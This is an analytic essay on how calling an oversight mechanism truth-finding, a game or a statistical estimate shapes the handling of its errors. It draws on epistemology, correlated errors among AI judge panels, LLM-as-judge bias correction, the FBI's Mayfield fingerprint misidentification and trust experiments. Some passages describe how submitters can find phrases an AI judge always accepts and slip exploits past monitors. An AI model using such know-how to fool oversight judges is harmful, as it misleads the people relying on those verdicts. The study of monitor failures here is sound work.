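# How calling an oversight mechanism truth-finding affects the way its failures are handled

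## What it means to say that a mechanism finds the truth

An oversight mechanism is a procedure that judges claims or outputs for people who cannot easily judge them themselves. Credit-rating agencies do this for investors who cannot analyse a bond, fact-checkers do it for readers, and AI models now do much of it for the developers of other AI models. All of them make mistakes. When a mistake comes to light, operators, users and sometimes courts have to decide how to classify it, and the operator's earlier description of the mechanism may bias them towards one answer.

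In an invented case, a town council uses an AI service to check statements in planning applications. One AI model argues for each statement, another argues against it, and a third picks the winner. The service was wrong on 5% of old statements whose answers the operator already knew. A developer now writes that a site has never flooded, and the service returns "true", but it turns out the site flooded in 1998.

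The council has the same wrong document on file however the mechanism is described, but the description affects how the error is handled. A truth-finding description presents the output as the truth or as objective fact, so the operator has issued a false statement, and somebody should retract it and find out how it got through. A game description presents the output as the result of a contest under rules, which a player may exploit. On that view, the honest side lost, and the interesting questions are about the winner's tactics and the rules that rewarded them. A statistical description presents the output as an estimate with a stated error rate under stated conditions. The flood case is then one of about fifty errors expected in every thousand verdicts, and nobody needs to explain it unless errors rise well above that rate.

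Lawyers argued about whether trials find the truth long before anyone raised the question about AI. The American judge Jerome Frank attacked adversarial trials in a chapter called "The Fight Theory vs the Truth Theory", which Bankowski (1981) took up again a generation later in *The value of truth*. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, described an arbiter who "decides which side wins what", and defended the American system for the basic rights it protects, which does not depend on how often juries are right.

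A distinction from the philosopher John Rawls shows how describing an oversight mechanism as a game can mislead. The reference entry *Procedural justice* (2015) explains that a criminal trial has a right outcome independent of the procedure (the guilty convicted, the innocent acquitted), though no procedure reaches it every time. A lottery has no independent right outcome, so whoever wins a fairly conducted draw is the rightful winner. Oversight mechanisms are like trials in this respect, because whether the site flooded does not depend on the procedure used to decide the question. Saying that a contest produced the verdict is therefore harmless, but it is a mistake to conclude that the verdict must be correct because the contest was fair.

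### Tracking the truth

Finding the truth has to mean more than being right on one occasion. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gave the best-known account of what more it means. A person's true belief tracks the truth when two further conditions hold:

- if the claim were not true, the person would not believe it;
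- if the claim were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick borrowed a story to show why a true belief can fall short of knowledge. A dictator dies, the first editions report it, and then every newspaper falsely denies it. One person misses the denials and still believes the truth, but only by luck, since the denials would have changed their mind as they did everyone else's. An oversight mechanism can also be right by luck, if it never received a misleading document that would have changed its verdict.

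In another example that Nozick borrows, a man called Henry drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. If the region is full of convincing papier-mâché barns, Henry does not know that this one is real, because he would have believed the same of a fake. If the fakes are all in another country, he may well know. His eyesight and the barn are the same in both versions. Likewise, whether a mechanism tracks the truth depends on the cases it will handle as well as on how it works.

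"Would believe" is hard to measure. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaced it with conditional probabilities, and in that form the idea carries over to a mechanism directly. Truth-tracking becomes a matter of two rates:

- P(verdict "true" | the claim is true);
- P(verdict "false" | the claim is false).

Both rates should be high. Roush thinks how high depends on how bad each kind of error is for the person doing the evaluating, so a hospital checking drug doses will set a stricter standard than the host of a pub quiz. Using probabilities also limits the influence of far-fetched cases. Roush imagines a cosmic ray that vaporises a tree and then stays in its place, looking exactly like it. Such a world closely resembles ours, but it is so unlikely that it hardly affects the rates.

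"Sensitivity" means different things in philosophy and statistics, which can confuse people who read across the two fields. Philosophers use it for the condition about false claims, and Becker and Black trace the term through Nozick and earlier writers in *The resilience of sensitivity*. In the statistics of testing, "sensitivity" is the rate of correct verdicts on true claims, and the rate for false claims is called "specificity".

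### Why a good checker can be wrong half the time

Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time on true claims and 90% of the time on false ones, and that one claim in ten is false. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false and the checker flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 true ones. Half of its 180 flags are therefore wrong, although neither rate has moved from 90%. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many false claims there were to begin with:

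| False claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

This checker's operator can truthfully report that it is 90% accurate, even though a critic can truthfully report that half of its accusations are unfounded. Neither figure alone is enough to establish whether the checker tracks the truth. If one claim in ten is false, a checker that passed every claim without reading it would also be 90% accurate. The philosophical paper *Tracking the Evidence* gives a similar example, in which someone believes, before a fair lottery, that each of 99 tickets will lose. Nearly all of these beliefs are right, but none of them tracks the truth, because the person would have believed the same of the winning ticket.

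Developers often publish the share of answers that an AI judge passed as if it were the share that were correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) begins with the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer and so gives every model a perfect score. A more realistic judge in the paper passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, this judge rightly passes 45% of all the answers and wrongly passes another 15%, so the model appears to score 60%. If the model's true score is above 75%, the judge makes it look worse than it is.

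The correction is simple algebra if both rates are known. If q₁ is the judge's accuracy rate on correct answers, q₀ is its accuracy rate on incorrect ones, and p is the share it passed, then the true share is (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which turns the 60% back into 50%. But an operator can state an error rate only after measuring q₁ and q₀ against ground truth established independently of the judge. In one worked case, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled examples to get the uncertainty interval under ten percentage points.

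### Adding more judges

Many mechanisms pool several judgments, and the usual justification is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the modern form. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right on a two-way question, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

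If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err on the same cases, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. If each is right only 40% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single judge.

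Independence requires more than stopping voters from influencing each other. A secret ballot does that, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, voters may still share evidence, concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot room, and any of these can mislead them together. The 40% case is realistic too, because even judges who are good on average will meet some class of cases, such as those with a plausible lying witness, in which most of them get it wrong. In those cases, a bigger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

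Correlated error, the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases, is severe among AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

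Kohli summarised the loss with a standard formula for effective sample size, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18, which is why the title refers to two votes. The "correct" answers were the majority votes of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items were chosen from those the annotators disagreed on most, so some of the judges' errors are disagreements with a contested human opinion. By Kohli's measure, the items' shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

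Better models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. The models averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. On a second, safety-related set of pairs, the models averaged 71% and the majority vote scored 68%. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), had found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found more overlap among their most accurate models, but using models from different developers barely reduced it. On the first set, the average correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among Google's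 Gemini models.

Models can agree on the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

An operator also cannot eliminate errors just by adding judges. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived a lower limit on the error rate of a majority vote for a simplified panel of identical judges. If each judge is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores behind their votes, the error rate approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. They measured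 correlations of about 0.6 between openly available models of different families. At that correlation, if each judge is right 80% of the time, the limit is about 14%, compared with a 20% error rate for one judge alone.

Agreement is most easily mistaken for truth when it is unanimous. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen independent advisers, each 70% accurate, were unanimously wrong on about one in twenty million items. With a correlation of 0.5 between advisers, they were unanimously wrong on about one in 66. A user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which kind of panel produced them. Kohli's real panel was right on 90.9% of its unanimous items, which is decent but far from certain.

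### Three accurate descriptions of one mechanism

All three descriptions fit the flooding example, because the service aims at a fact, runs a contest, and has a measured error rate. If the honest side wins 95% of the time, both when the statement is true and when it is false, the contest is also a truth-tracking mechanism with two rates of 95%. A game or an estimate can track the truth, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Promoters have called prediction markets truth machines, and some designers of AI debate hope that honest arguments will win, but only a proof or a measurement can show that either group is right.

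A proof, such as Condorcet's, holds only where its assumptions hold, and a measured error rate holds only for cases like those in the test. Describing the mechanism as a game is useful here, because developers who learn which statements slip past the judge can submit more of them. The 5% figure then stops being accurate, even though nobody has altered the service.

Because the descriptions are compatible, operators can also switch between them. An operator can promise the council "the facts" in its brochure and, after the flood, answer that the service was only ever 95% accurate. Promoting a mechanism under a stronger description and defending it under a weaker one after a failure is a shift of description, and it can happen without anyone stating a false number.

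### What would count as an effect of the description

If the choice of description matters, it should change what people do. Operators might investigate an error they regard as a false statement but only count one they regard as expected. Their incident responses can be compared by whether they detect, explain and correct the error, notify those affected and change the mechanism. Users might differ in trust calibration, which is how well their reliance on a mechanism matches how often it is right. Courts and regulators might hold an operator to a promise of fact but excuse an opinion or a forecast.

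Comparing real mechanisms on these points can easily mislead. A rating agency and a pollster use different language, but the agency is also typically paid by the issuers whose bonds it rates, while an election exposes the pollster's error in a single night. The two also face different laws and involve different sums of money. If the agency responds to failure differently, its language is only one possible cause, and perhaps a minor one. Operators also choose their descriptions, often on legal advice. Fear of a lawsuit could lead an operator both to use cautious wording and to respond guardedly to an error, so the two would occur together even if the wording had no effect.

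The cleanest way to isolate the effect of wording is an experiment that shows people the same mechanism making the same error and varies only the words used to describe it. But such experiments mostly measure how strangers react to a short text, and an operator with customers, insurers and a reputation to protect may behave quite differently. Case histories cover real operators, but they don't separate the effect of wording from other causes. The most useful are those in which one operator changed its wording while its business and the law stayed the same, or kept its wording while the law changed.

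## How the description changes the response to an error

When the council finds out about the 1998 flood, an operator that has promised the truth will correct the file and tell the council. Its staff will then assume that somebody or something judged badly, so they will check which documents the models read, whether the judge tends to favour developers, and whether an employee interfered.

An operator that thinks of the service as a game will rerun the case with different arguments. Suppose the developer's survey began in 2005 and found no flooding on record, and the opposing model's arguments never questioned when the record started. The operator will see the failure as a winning move that other developers can copy. This developer may have broken no rule, so responsibility falls on whoever wrote the rules. The fix is a new rule requiring anyone who claims something never happened to state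 the period their records cover. The operator also has a reason not to disclose the exploit until the rule is in place, because disclosure would teach other developers to use it.

When the mechanism is described statistically, the staff add the error to a tally and investigate further only if the tally is unusually high. They may publish an annual accuracy figure based on the tally without telling the council that its own verdict was one of the errors.

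| | Truth-finding | Game | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | One false verdict | A move that beats the judge and can be repeated | More errors than the stated rate allows |
| Evidence sought | Signs of bias, carelessness or misconduct | Reruns with the arguments changed | An audit of many verdicts |
| Who is responsible | The person or model that judged | The designer of the rules | Whoever stated the rate |
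| What gets repaired | The verdict | The rules | The model or the stated rate |
| Who is told | Everyone who relied on the verdict | The designers first | Readers of the accuracy figures |

An operator could do all of this after every error, and a good one would do most of it. The description probably matters most when staff are busy and stop at the first satisfactory answer.

### When a count of errors points to a fault

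To use the statistical response, an operator has to tell bad luck from a broken service. If each verdict has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, n verdicts should contain about np errors, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At a claimed accuracy of 95%, 1,000 verdicts should contain about 50 errors, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. A count of 58 is unremarkable, since a service with that accuracy would make 58 or more errors in about one batch in seven. It would make 80 or more in only about one batch in 30,000, so a count of 80 indicates a fault.

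The test is much worse at detecting small increases in the error rate. If the operator investigates whenever a batch contains 65 errors or more, about one healthy batch in fifty will raise a false alarm, which seems tolerable. But if the true error rate rises from 5% to 6%, the operator will miss the change in nearly three batches out of four, while users receive ten extra false verdicts per thousand.

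A bigger problem is the assumption of independence. If the 1,000 statements come from 50 planning applications with 20 statements each, and every statement in an application relies on the same consultant's report, then a report that misleads the judge makes all 20 verdicts wrong. The operator has only 50 independent cases and should expect two or three to go wrong. Four misleading reports would produce 80 errors, and a healthy service would produce at least that many in about a quarter of batches. It would produce no errors in about one batch in thirteen, so neither result proves much about the service.

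If ρ is the average correlation between errors on different cases, the variance of the number of errors in n verdicts is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 verdicts, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 6.9 to about 23, so 80 errors is only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. A panel of AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because models tend to fail on the same cases, and a run of similar statements can mislead the whole panel.

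An exploit can also go unnoticed when the error count is normal. Suppose 48 of the 58 errors are ordinary, and the other ten come from one developer who has found a phrase that the judge always accepts. The batch still passes the test. But the phrase worked all ten times, whereas ten ordinary false statements would have produced perhaps one wrong verdict, and the developer can use it as often as they like. An operator that finds an exploit like this should fix it even if the overall error count is normal.

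All of these tests require a count of the errors that occurred, which can be much larger than the count of errors that were discovered. For years, fingerprint examiners based their arguments on the number of discovered errors.

### Fingerprints and the zero error rate

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the partial and often smudged mark that a finger leaves at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's "known or potential" error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Cole (2005) recounts in *More than Zero* that examiners, instead of measuring their error rate, joined the government's lawyers in telling courts that it was zero.

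Stephen Meagher of the FBI explained the reasoning at a hearing in 1999. He divided errors into methodological and practitioner errors, and said that an examiner who followed the method properly would make no methodological errors. The argument spread, and one examiner advised colleagues to testify that the error rate of the science is zero and to nod at the jury while saying so, because the jurors would nod back.

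Cole objects that the examiner's judgment *is* the method, so an error rate that leaves out the examiner is like a crash rate for cars that nobody is driving. Examiners also attributed every known mistake to the practitioner, so the method's error rate would have been zero however bad the technique was.

The FBI scientist Bruce Budowle offered the same court another defence. He compared past errors to a spelling mistake he used to make before his computer had a spell-checker, and argued that a corrected mistake should no longer count. This is partly reasonable, since a real repair changes the error rate. But the operator still has to measure the new rate, and Cole points out that by Budowle's reasoning nobody could ever calculate an error rate, because every known error is in the past.

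Cole collected 22 publicly reported cases in which examiners had attributed a print to the wrong person, and argued that many more had gone undetected. He also pooled two decades of proficiency tests, in which about 0.8% of comparisons ended in a false match. American laboratories received 238,135 requests for latent print work in 2002, so the same rate would have meant about 1,905 false matches that year. This figure is only a rough illustration of scale, because the tests were sent by post and nobody knows how their difficulty compares with real casework. Cole accepts that they may overstate or understate the true rate.

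The law helped to produce both the language of infallibility and the lack of data on examiners' errors, so the language alone does not explain why the data was missing. Courts were already admitting examiners' testimony without that data, so, as Cole argues, examiners could only lose by running a study that found errors. He also thinks that examiners were tempted to make a bolder claim than they otherwise would have because the Supreme Court asked about error rates.

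### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, bombs in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a latent print on a bag of detonators and sent images of it abroad. An FBI examiner ran the print through the bureau's database and matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and an independent, court-appointed expert agreed. The FBI's application for a warrant described the match as a "100% identification", and Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the identification. Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

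The FBI had an early chance to catch the mistake when the Spanish police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The head of the FBI's fingerprint unit went to Madrid to defend the match, and afterwards told a prosecutor that the Spanish had analysed the print in less depth. He was relying on tiny details such as pores and the edges of ridges. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, part of a 2006 Justice Department review, found that none of the tiny details the FBI had cited corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints.

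The review traced the original error to an unusual likeness between the two men's fingerprints, which had as many as ten features in similar positions. After seeing Mayfield's print, the first examiner changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked in the latent print, though he had been right the first time about four of them. He also began to find matching features that did not exist, which brought the total to 15.

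The Inspector General attributed the FBI's failure to reconsider mainly to the similarity of the fingerprints and the laboratory's "faith in the expertise and infallibility of its examiners and methods". This is good evidence that a belief in infallibility delayed the discovery of an error, though it doesn't show that the public wording created the belief. The review also concluded that what investigators had learned about Mayfield, including his Muslim faith and his work as a lawyer for a convicted terrorist, had probably contributed. The unit chief admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

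Once it had accepted the error, the laboratory looked for its cause in the wrong places. The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* describes internal briefings that put the mistake down to "human error", an explanation that the review called "ultimately unenlightening". Four experienced people had made the same mistake, and the 11 pages of standards that governed the FBI examiners' work were so vague that the examiners had not broken any specific rule. For a time the laboratory also publicly blamed the quality of the digital image. It rechecked 16 earlier matches from digital images and confirmed them all, but image quality had not caused the error, so the recheck revealed very little. Operators elsewhere have differed over whether to look for the cause in people or in methods. xAI has blamed failures of its chatbot Grok on unauthorised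 changes to its instructions, while pollsters have held inquiries into their own methods after wrongly predicting an election result.

The laboratory suspended its three examiners from casework on 28 May. The day before, it had obtained written explanations from them, all saying that the print was too poor to use. The laboratory then used the same print to identify Daoud. The Inspector General called this part of the process "an empty exercise" and recommended that someone other than the people who made an error establish its cause.

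An operator that thought of identification as a game might have noticed sooner that the database search was a source of errors. A search of millions of prints finds the true source if it is there, but it also finds the strangers' prints that an examiner is most likely to mistake for a match. A member of the profession's certification board told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years, and that all but one had begun with a computer search. Retraining one examiner will not remove this recurring weakness. The Inspector General suggested changing the rules so that a second independent examiner would check any match based on a single print from a database search.

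The number of known errors would not have caused alarm. The unit had made thousands of identifications since 2001, and the misidentification of Mayfield was the first publicly exposed error by an FBI latent print examiner. One error in thousands is a far lower rate than the 0.8% in the proficiency tests. A manager who looked only at the statistics could have called the case a rare but expected event and changed nothing.

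The FBI, which had claimed to be infallible, apologised to Mayfield and his family and brought in an international panel of experts. Its account of the error and its corrective actions appeared as Stacey (2005), *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case*. Seven review teams, with no members from the fingerprint unit, examined 41 issues and called for fuller documentation, checks by examiners who don't know the first result, and controlled tests of accuracy. The laboratory also began checking the cases of prisoners awaiting execution. By January 2005, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence Concerns Prompt FBI to Reexamine Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), it had looked at at least 92 cases and confirmed its conclusions in all ten that involved its fingerprint work.

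So the same claim to the truth may have made the FBI slow to admit the error and thorough in dealing with it afterwards. The identification of Daoud came in between and left the laboratory with no plausible way to defend the match. Publicity and the arrest of an innocent man must also account for much of the effort, so it is hard to know how much the description contributed. One of the examiners who had confirmed the match did not change his mind about fingerprints, and told a reporter, "They're infallible."

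### What examiners can say in court now

Official descriptions have since become more statistical. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the research and concluded that fingerprint comparison is a valid but subjective method, with a false positive rate that is "substantial" and probably higher than many jurors expect. It estimated that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. Because these estimates differ so much, a witness who quotes an error rate also needs to say which examiners and what kind of prints were tested.

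The Justice Department approved uniform language for its examiners' testimony in 2018. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert evidence has stated explicitly that the side presenting an expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not to be reliable. Sinins and Biglin (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Wilson Center for Science and Justice*, written on behalf of Cole and others, argue that the profession itself has abandoned the arguments that won it the early court challenges and, in particular, no longer treats the uniqueness of fingerprints as proof that examiners are accurate.

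The brief concerned a New Jersey burglary case in which only fingerprints linked the defendant, French Lee, to the crime. The trial judge had told the expert to speak of a reasonable degree of probability and to avoid claiming a 100% match. The expert testified that in his opinion the prints came from the same source as Lee's, which a juror could easily have taken for a statement of fact. The jury, which had received no instructions on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, convicted Lee.

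In June 2026 the state's highest court unanimously decided that the trial judge should first have held a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable. The judge had relied on a century of acceptance by the courts. In *State v. French G. Lee*, Chief Justice Rabner (2026) considered that insufficient but took no view on what a hearing would find. The New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct one between September 2026 and March 2027. If the evidence is found reliable, Messano must also recommend any limits on how experts present it. The Innocence Project had asked for strict limits and full jury instructions, according to *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026), a summary by Morgan Lewis, the firm that represented the organization.

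### Blameless reviews and error budgets

Many companies that run large online services use blameless post-incident reviews to separate learning from blame. The people involved in an outage write down what they saw, what they did and why it seemed sensible, on the understanding that nobody will punish them for an honest account. The team then asks what would have led another competent person to do the same, and changes that. *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors*, an expert group's report published by NIST, recommends a similar "systems approach" for the fingerprint profession.

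The Mayfield case shows why detailed accounts are valuable. Kenneth Moses, the independent expert, later gave talks about his mistake. He described the moment when eight shared features persuaded him, because he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing so many. The FBI examiners' statements contained nothing as useful. The Inspector General suspected that the examiners had written them in haste. They may also have feared for their jobs, even though the laboratory did not regard its corrective measures as punishment.

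An error budget is the amount of failure a team agrees to tolerate over a period. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the figures recover. The team has to measure its failures, and it decides how to respond to too many of them before anyone has a particular failure to defend.

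An operator could manage a checking service in the same way, but would have to set the budget carefully. A service that is right 95% of the time will make more than 50 errors in nearly half of its batches of 1,000, so a limit of 50 would often set off false alarms. A much looser limit could become an excuse to ignore mistakes that were easy to prevent.

Users usually notice an outage within minutes, and it ends when the service comes back, but a false verdict can sit in a council's files for years, and improving the service won't remove it. An operator with an error budget therefore still needs a rule that it corrects every error it learns of and tells the people affected, whether or not the budget has run out. It would also need separate limits for different kinds of claim, since a wrong verdict about flooding can do far more harm than one about the height of a fence.

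## How the description changes what users expect and forgive

A council usually reads a checking service's brochure before it sees any verdicts. Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how the brochure will affect the council's later judgment. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a council that expects the truth will read a doubtful verdict generously and rate the service highly. According to contrast theory, people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got, so the flood error will anger a council that expected the truth more than one that expected five verdicts in a hundred to be wrong.

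If the assimilation theory is right, a truth-finding description protects the operator when the mechanism fails, but if the contrast theory is right, it makes every visible error more damaging to the operator.

### The toddler and the travel professional

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). Their participants planned a trip from Montreal by chatting with what they took to be an AI agent. Five customer-support workers typed the replies, using a database of flights and hotels. They did not know which description each participant had read, so the agent behaved in much the same way for everyone. Only the introduction varied. Participants read that the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, except for a control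 group, which read no metaphor.

In two studies with a total of 260 participants, people talked with the agent. In the first, people who had read a competent-sounding metaphor expected the agent to be more usable than those who had read the toddler or teenager metaphor did (an average of 3.10 out of 5 against 2.41). After the conversation the order reversed, with average ratings of 3.58 for the competent metaphors and 4.02 for the others. People who had expected little were also more willing to keep using the agent (4.25 against 3.42) and to cooperate with it. The vocabulary in the chats did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the difference in expectations caused the difference in ratings.

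The results for warmth fit assimilation theory a little better. People who expected a warm agent were more willing to cooperate with it and talked to it for about four minutes longer, but were not significantly more willing to keep using it.

The result on competence favours contrast theory, but it doesn't quite show that users penalise an agent for falling short of its description. Even people who expected a competent agent rated it higher after using it than before. They were pleasantly surprised, though less so than people who had expected a toddler. The second study, which added metaphors of middling competence, also suggests that only an extremely modest description makes users much more willing to keep using the agent. Average willingness was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the "young student", 3.45 for the "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. Operators are unlikely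 to describe a fact-checker as modestly as the toddler metaphor does.

The agent also never failed at the task. It sometimes had to admit that it lacked information, which is a much smaller disappointment than a false verdict about a flood. Khadpe and colleagues leave the effect of outright failure to later research, so their experiment is better evidence about expectations than about forgiveness.

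In a third study, 80 other people read one of the descriptions but never used the agent. Their willingness to try it averaged 2.95 out of 5 for the competent metaphors and 1.50 for the incompetent ones. They also thought they would be more cooperative towards an agent described as competent and more tolerant of its errors. These predictions were roughly the opposite of what the first study found among people who had used the agent.

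This gives sellers an incentive to use strong descriptions, which attract buyers straight away, while any disappointment comes later. Suppose two services have the same 5% error rate, but one is advertised as providing "the facts" and the other as 95% accurate. The first may well win the council's contract, and if the contract runs for several years, the operator can tolerate some disappointment. The difference in appeal is probably smaller than in the experiment, because "95% accurate" is a more attractive description than "toddler".

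Khadpe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which designers attract users with a metaphor that implies competence, then lower their expectations as soon as the conversation starts, for instance by having the agent mention that it is still learning. This seems harmless for a travel bot. But the buyer of an oversight mechanism would sign a contract based on the stronger description and hear a slightly weaker one afterwards. Still, it is much better for the buyer to hear the weaker description before an error than after one.

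### Labels and accuracy figures

Operators mostly choose between words closer in meaning than "toddler" and "professional", and such choices often make no measurable difference. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people a definition of either trustworthy or reliable AI, and then three scenarios about systems that help drivers plan, park and steer. They had predicted that people would blame a "trustworthy" system less. Average blame was 3.50 out of 5 for the trustworthy system and 3.52 for the reliable one, and the confidence interval allows a difference of at most about 0.14 points in either direction. Ratings of accountability didn't differ significantly either.

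The "trustworthy" label did raise two of eight other ratings. People thought the technology would be slightly easier to learn, a result that only just reached significance, and they were more inclined to agree that it cares about our well-being. The second effect may come from the definition's wording, because they had just read that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

Human-like language may not make people trust machines too much, despite its reputation for doing so. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two short pitches for each of 16 fictional products, one in human-like terms (the system "knows" or "decides") and one in technical terms. They asked 954 people to choose between pairs of similar products. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the human-like version 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%),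 which is no significant preference. The human-like wording seemed to help some products, such as personal assistants, and in one of the two studies it hurt a pair of drone systems. Several participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less damage. People may care more about what a product does than how it is described.

The metaphors people come up with themselves are more closely related to trust. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human-likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. But people who already distrust AI are more likely to call it a thief, so this doesn't show that hearing the word makes other people trust it less.

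Accuracy figures come closer to a statistical description, but they can raise people's trust even when the accuracy is low. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect deception with help from a machine learning model. They trusted the model more when the researchers stated its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question. This increase in trust almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency.

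Users can take a percentage as a sign of quality whatever its value, so publishing one does not necessarily help them calibrate their trust. "Wrong on about 50 statements in every 1,000" may serve a council better than "95% accurate", although the two mean the same thing. Readers of probabilistic election forecasts have similar trouble with percentages.

The effect of a high accuracy figure also seems to wear off. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) summarises an earlier experiment in which people trusted a system more when it was described as highly accurate, but the effect shrank once they had seen it perform worse than claimed. Both theories could therefore be right, with the description shaping trust at first and experience correcting it later, although that correction depends on users noticing the errors.

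### When nobody tells the user the right answer

Unlike travellers, who can usually tell whether they got the flight they wanted, a council that buys verdicts on planning applications mostly can't tell whether they are right, which is why it bought them. Suppose the council learns the truth about a random 20 of 1,000 statements. If 5% of the statements are wrong, it should expect to discover one error and miss 49, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will discover none. If it was promised truth, it could go on believing that promise for years without seeing any shortfall to resent.

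*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's reliance on an adviser changes when they know the right answers and when they don't. In the first three experiments, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

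| Experiment | Students learned the right answers after each conversation | Switched to the helpful adviser's answer | Switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two experiments ended with a question the student had felt unsure about. The third was a harder test for the adviser because it ended with a question the student had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence, and every adviser argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also decided at random who would receive feedback, so its effect in this experiment can't come from having recruited different students.

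When students got feedback, they learned to discount an adviser that kept getting things wrong, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence. In the third experiment, the unhelpful adviser did better than the helpful one, by 48% to 38%, but those two groups had only 97 students, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because learning the adviser's record from feedback did not protect these students once the adviser changed. It had been right four times out of four, so they had good reason to trust it, and its wrong advice then led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. A council would be in the same position if its service had been accurate for years and a developer then discovered a phrase that the judge always accepts.

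The instructions warned students that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically, but a lot of misplaced trust remained. Because every student saw the warning, we can't tell from the experiments how much it helped. Operators shouldn't expect much from a similar line at the bottom of each verdict.

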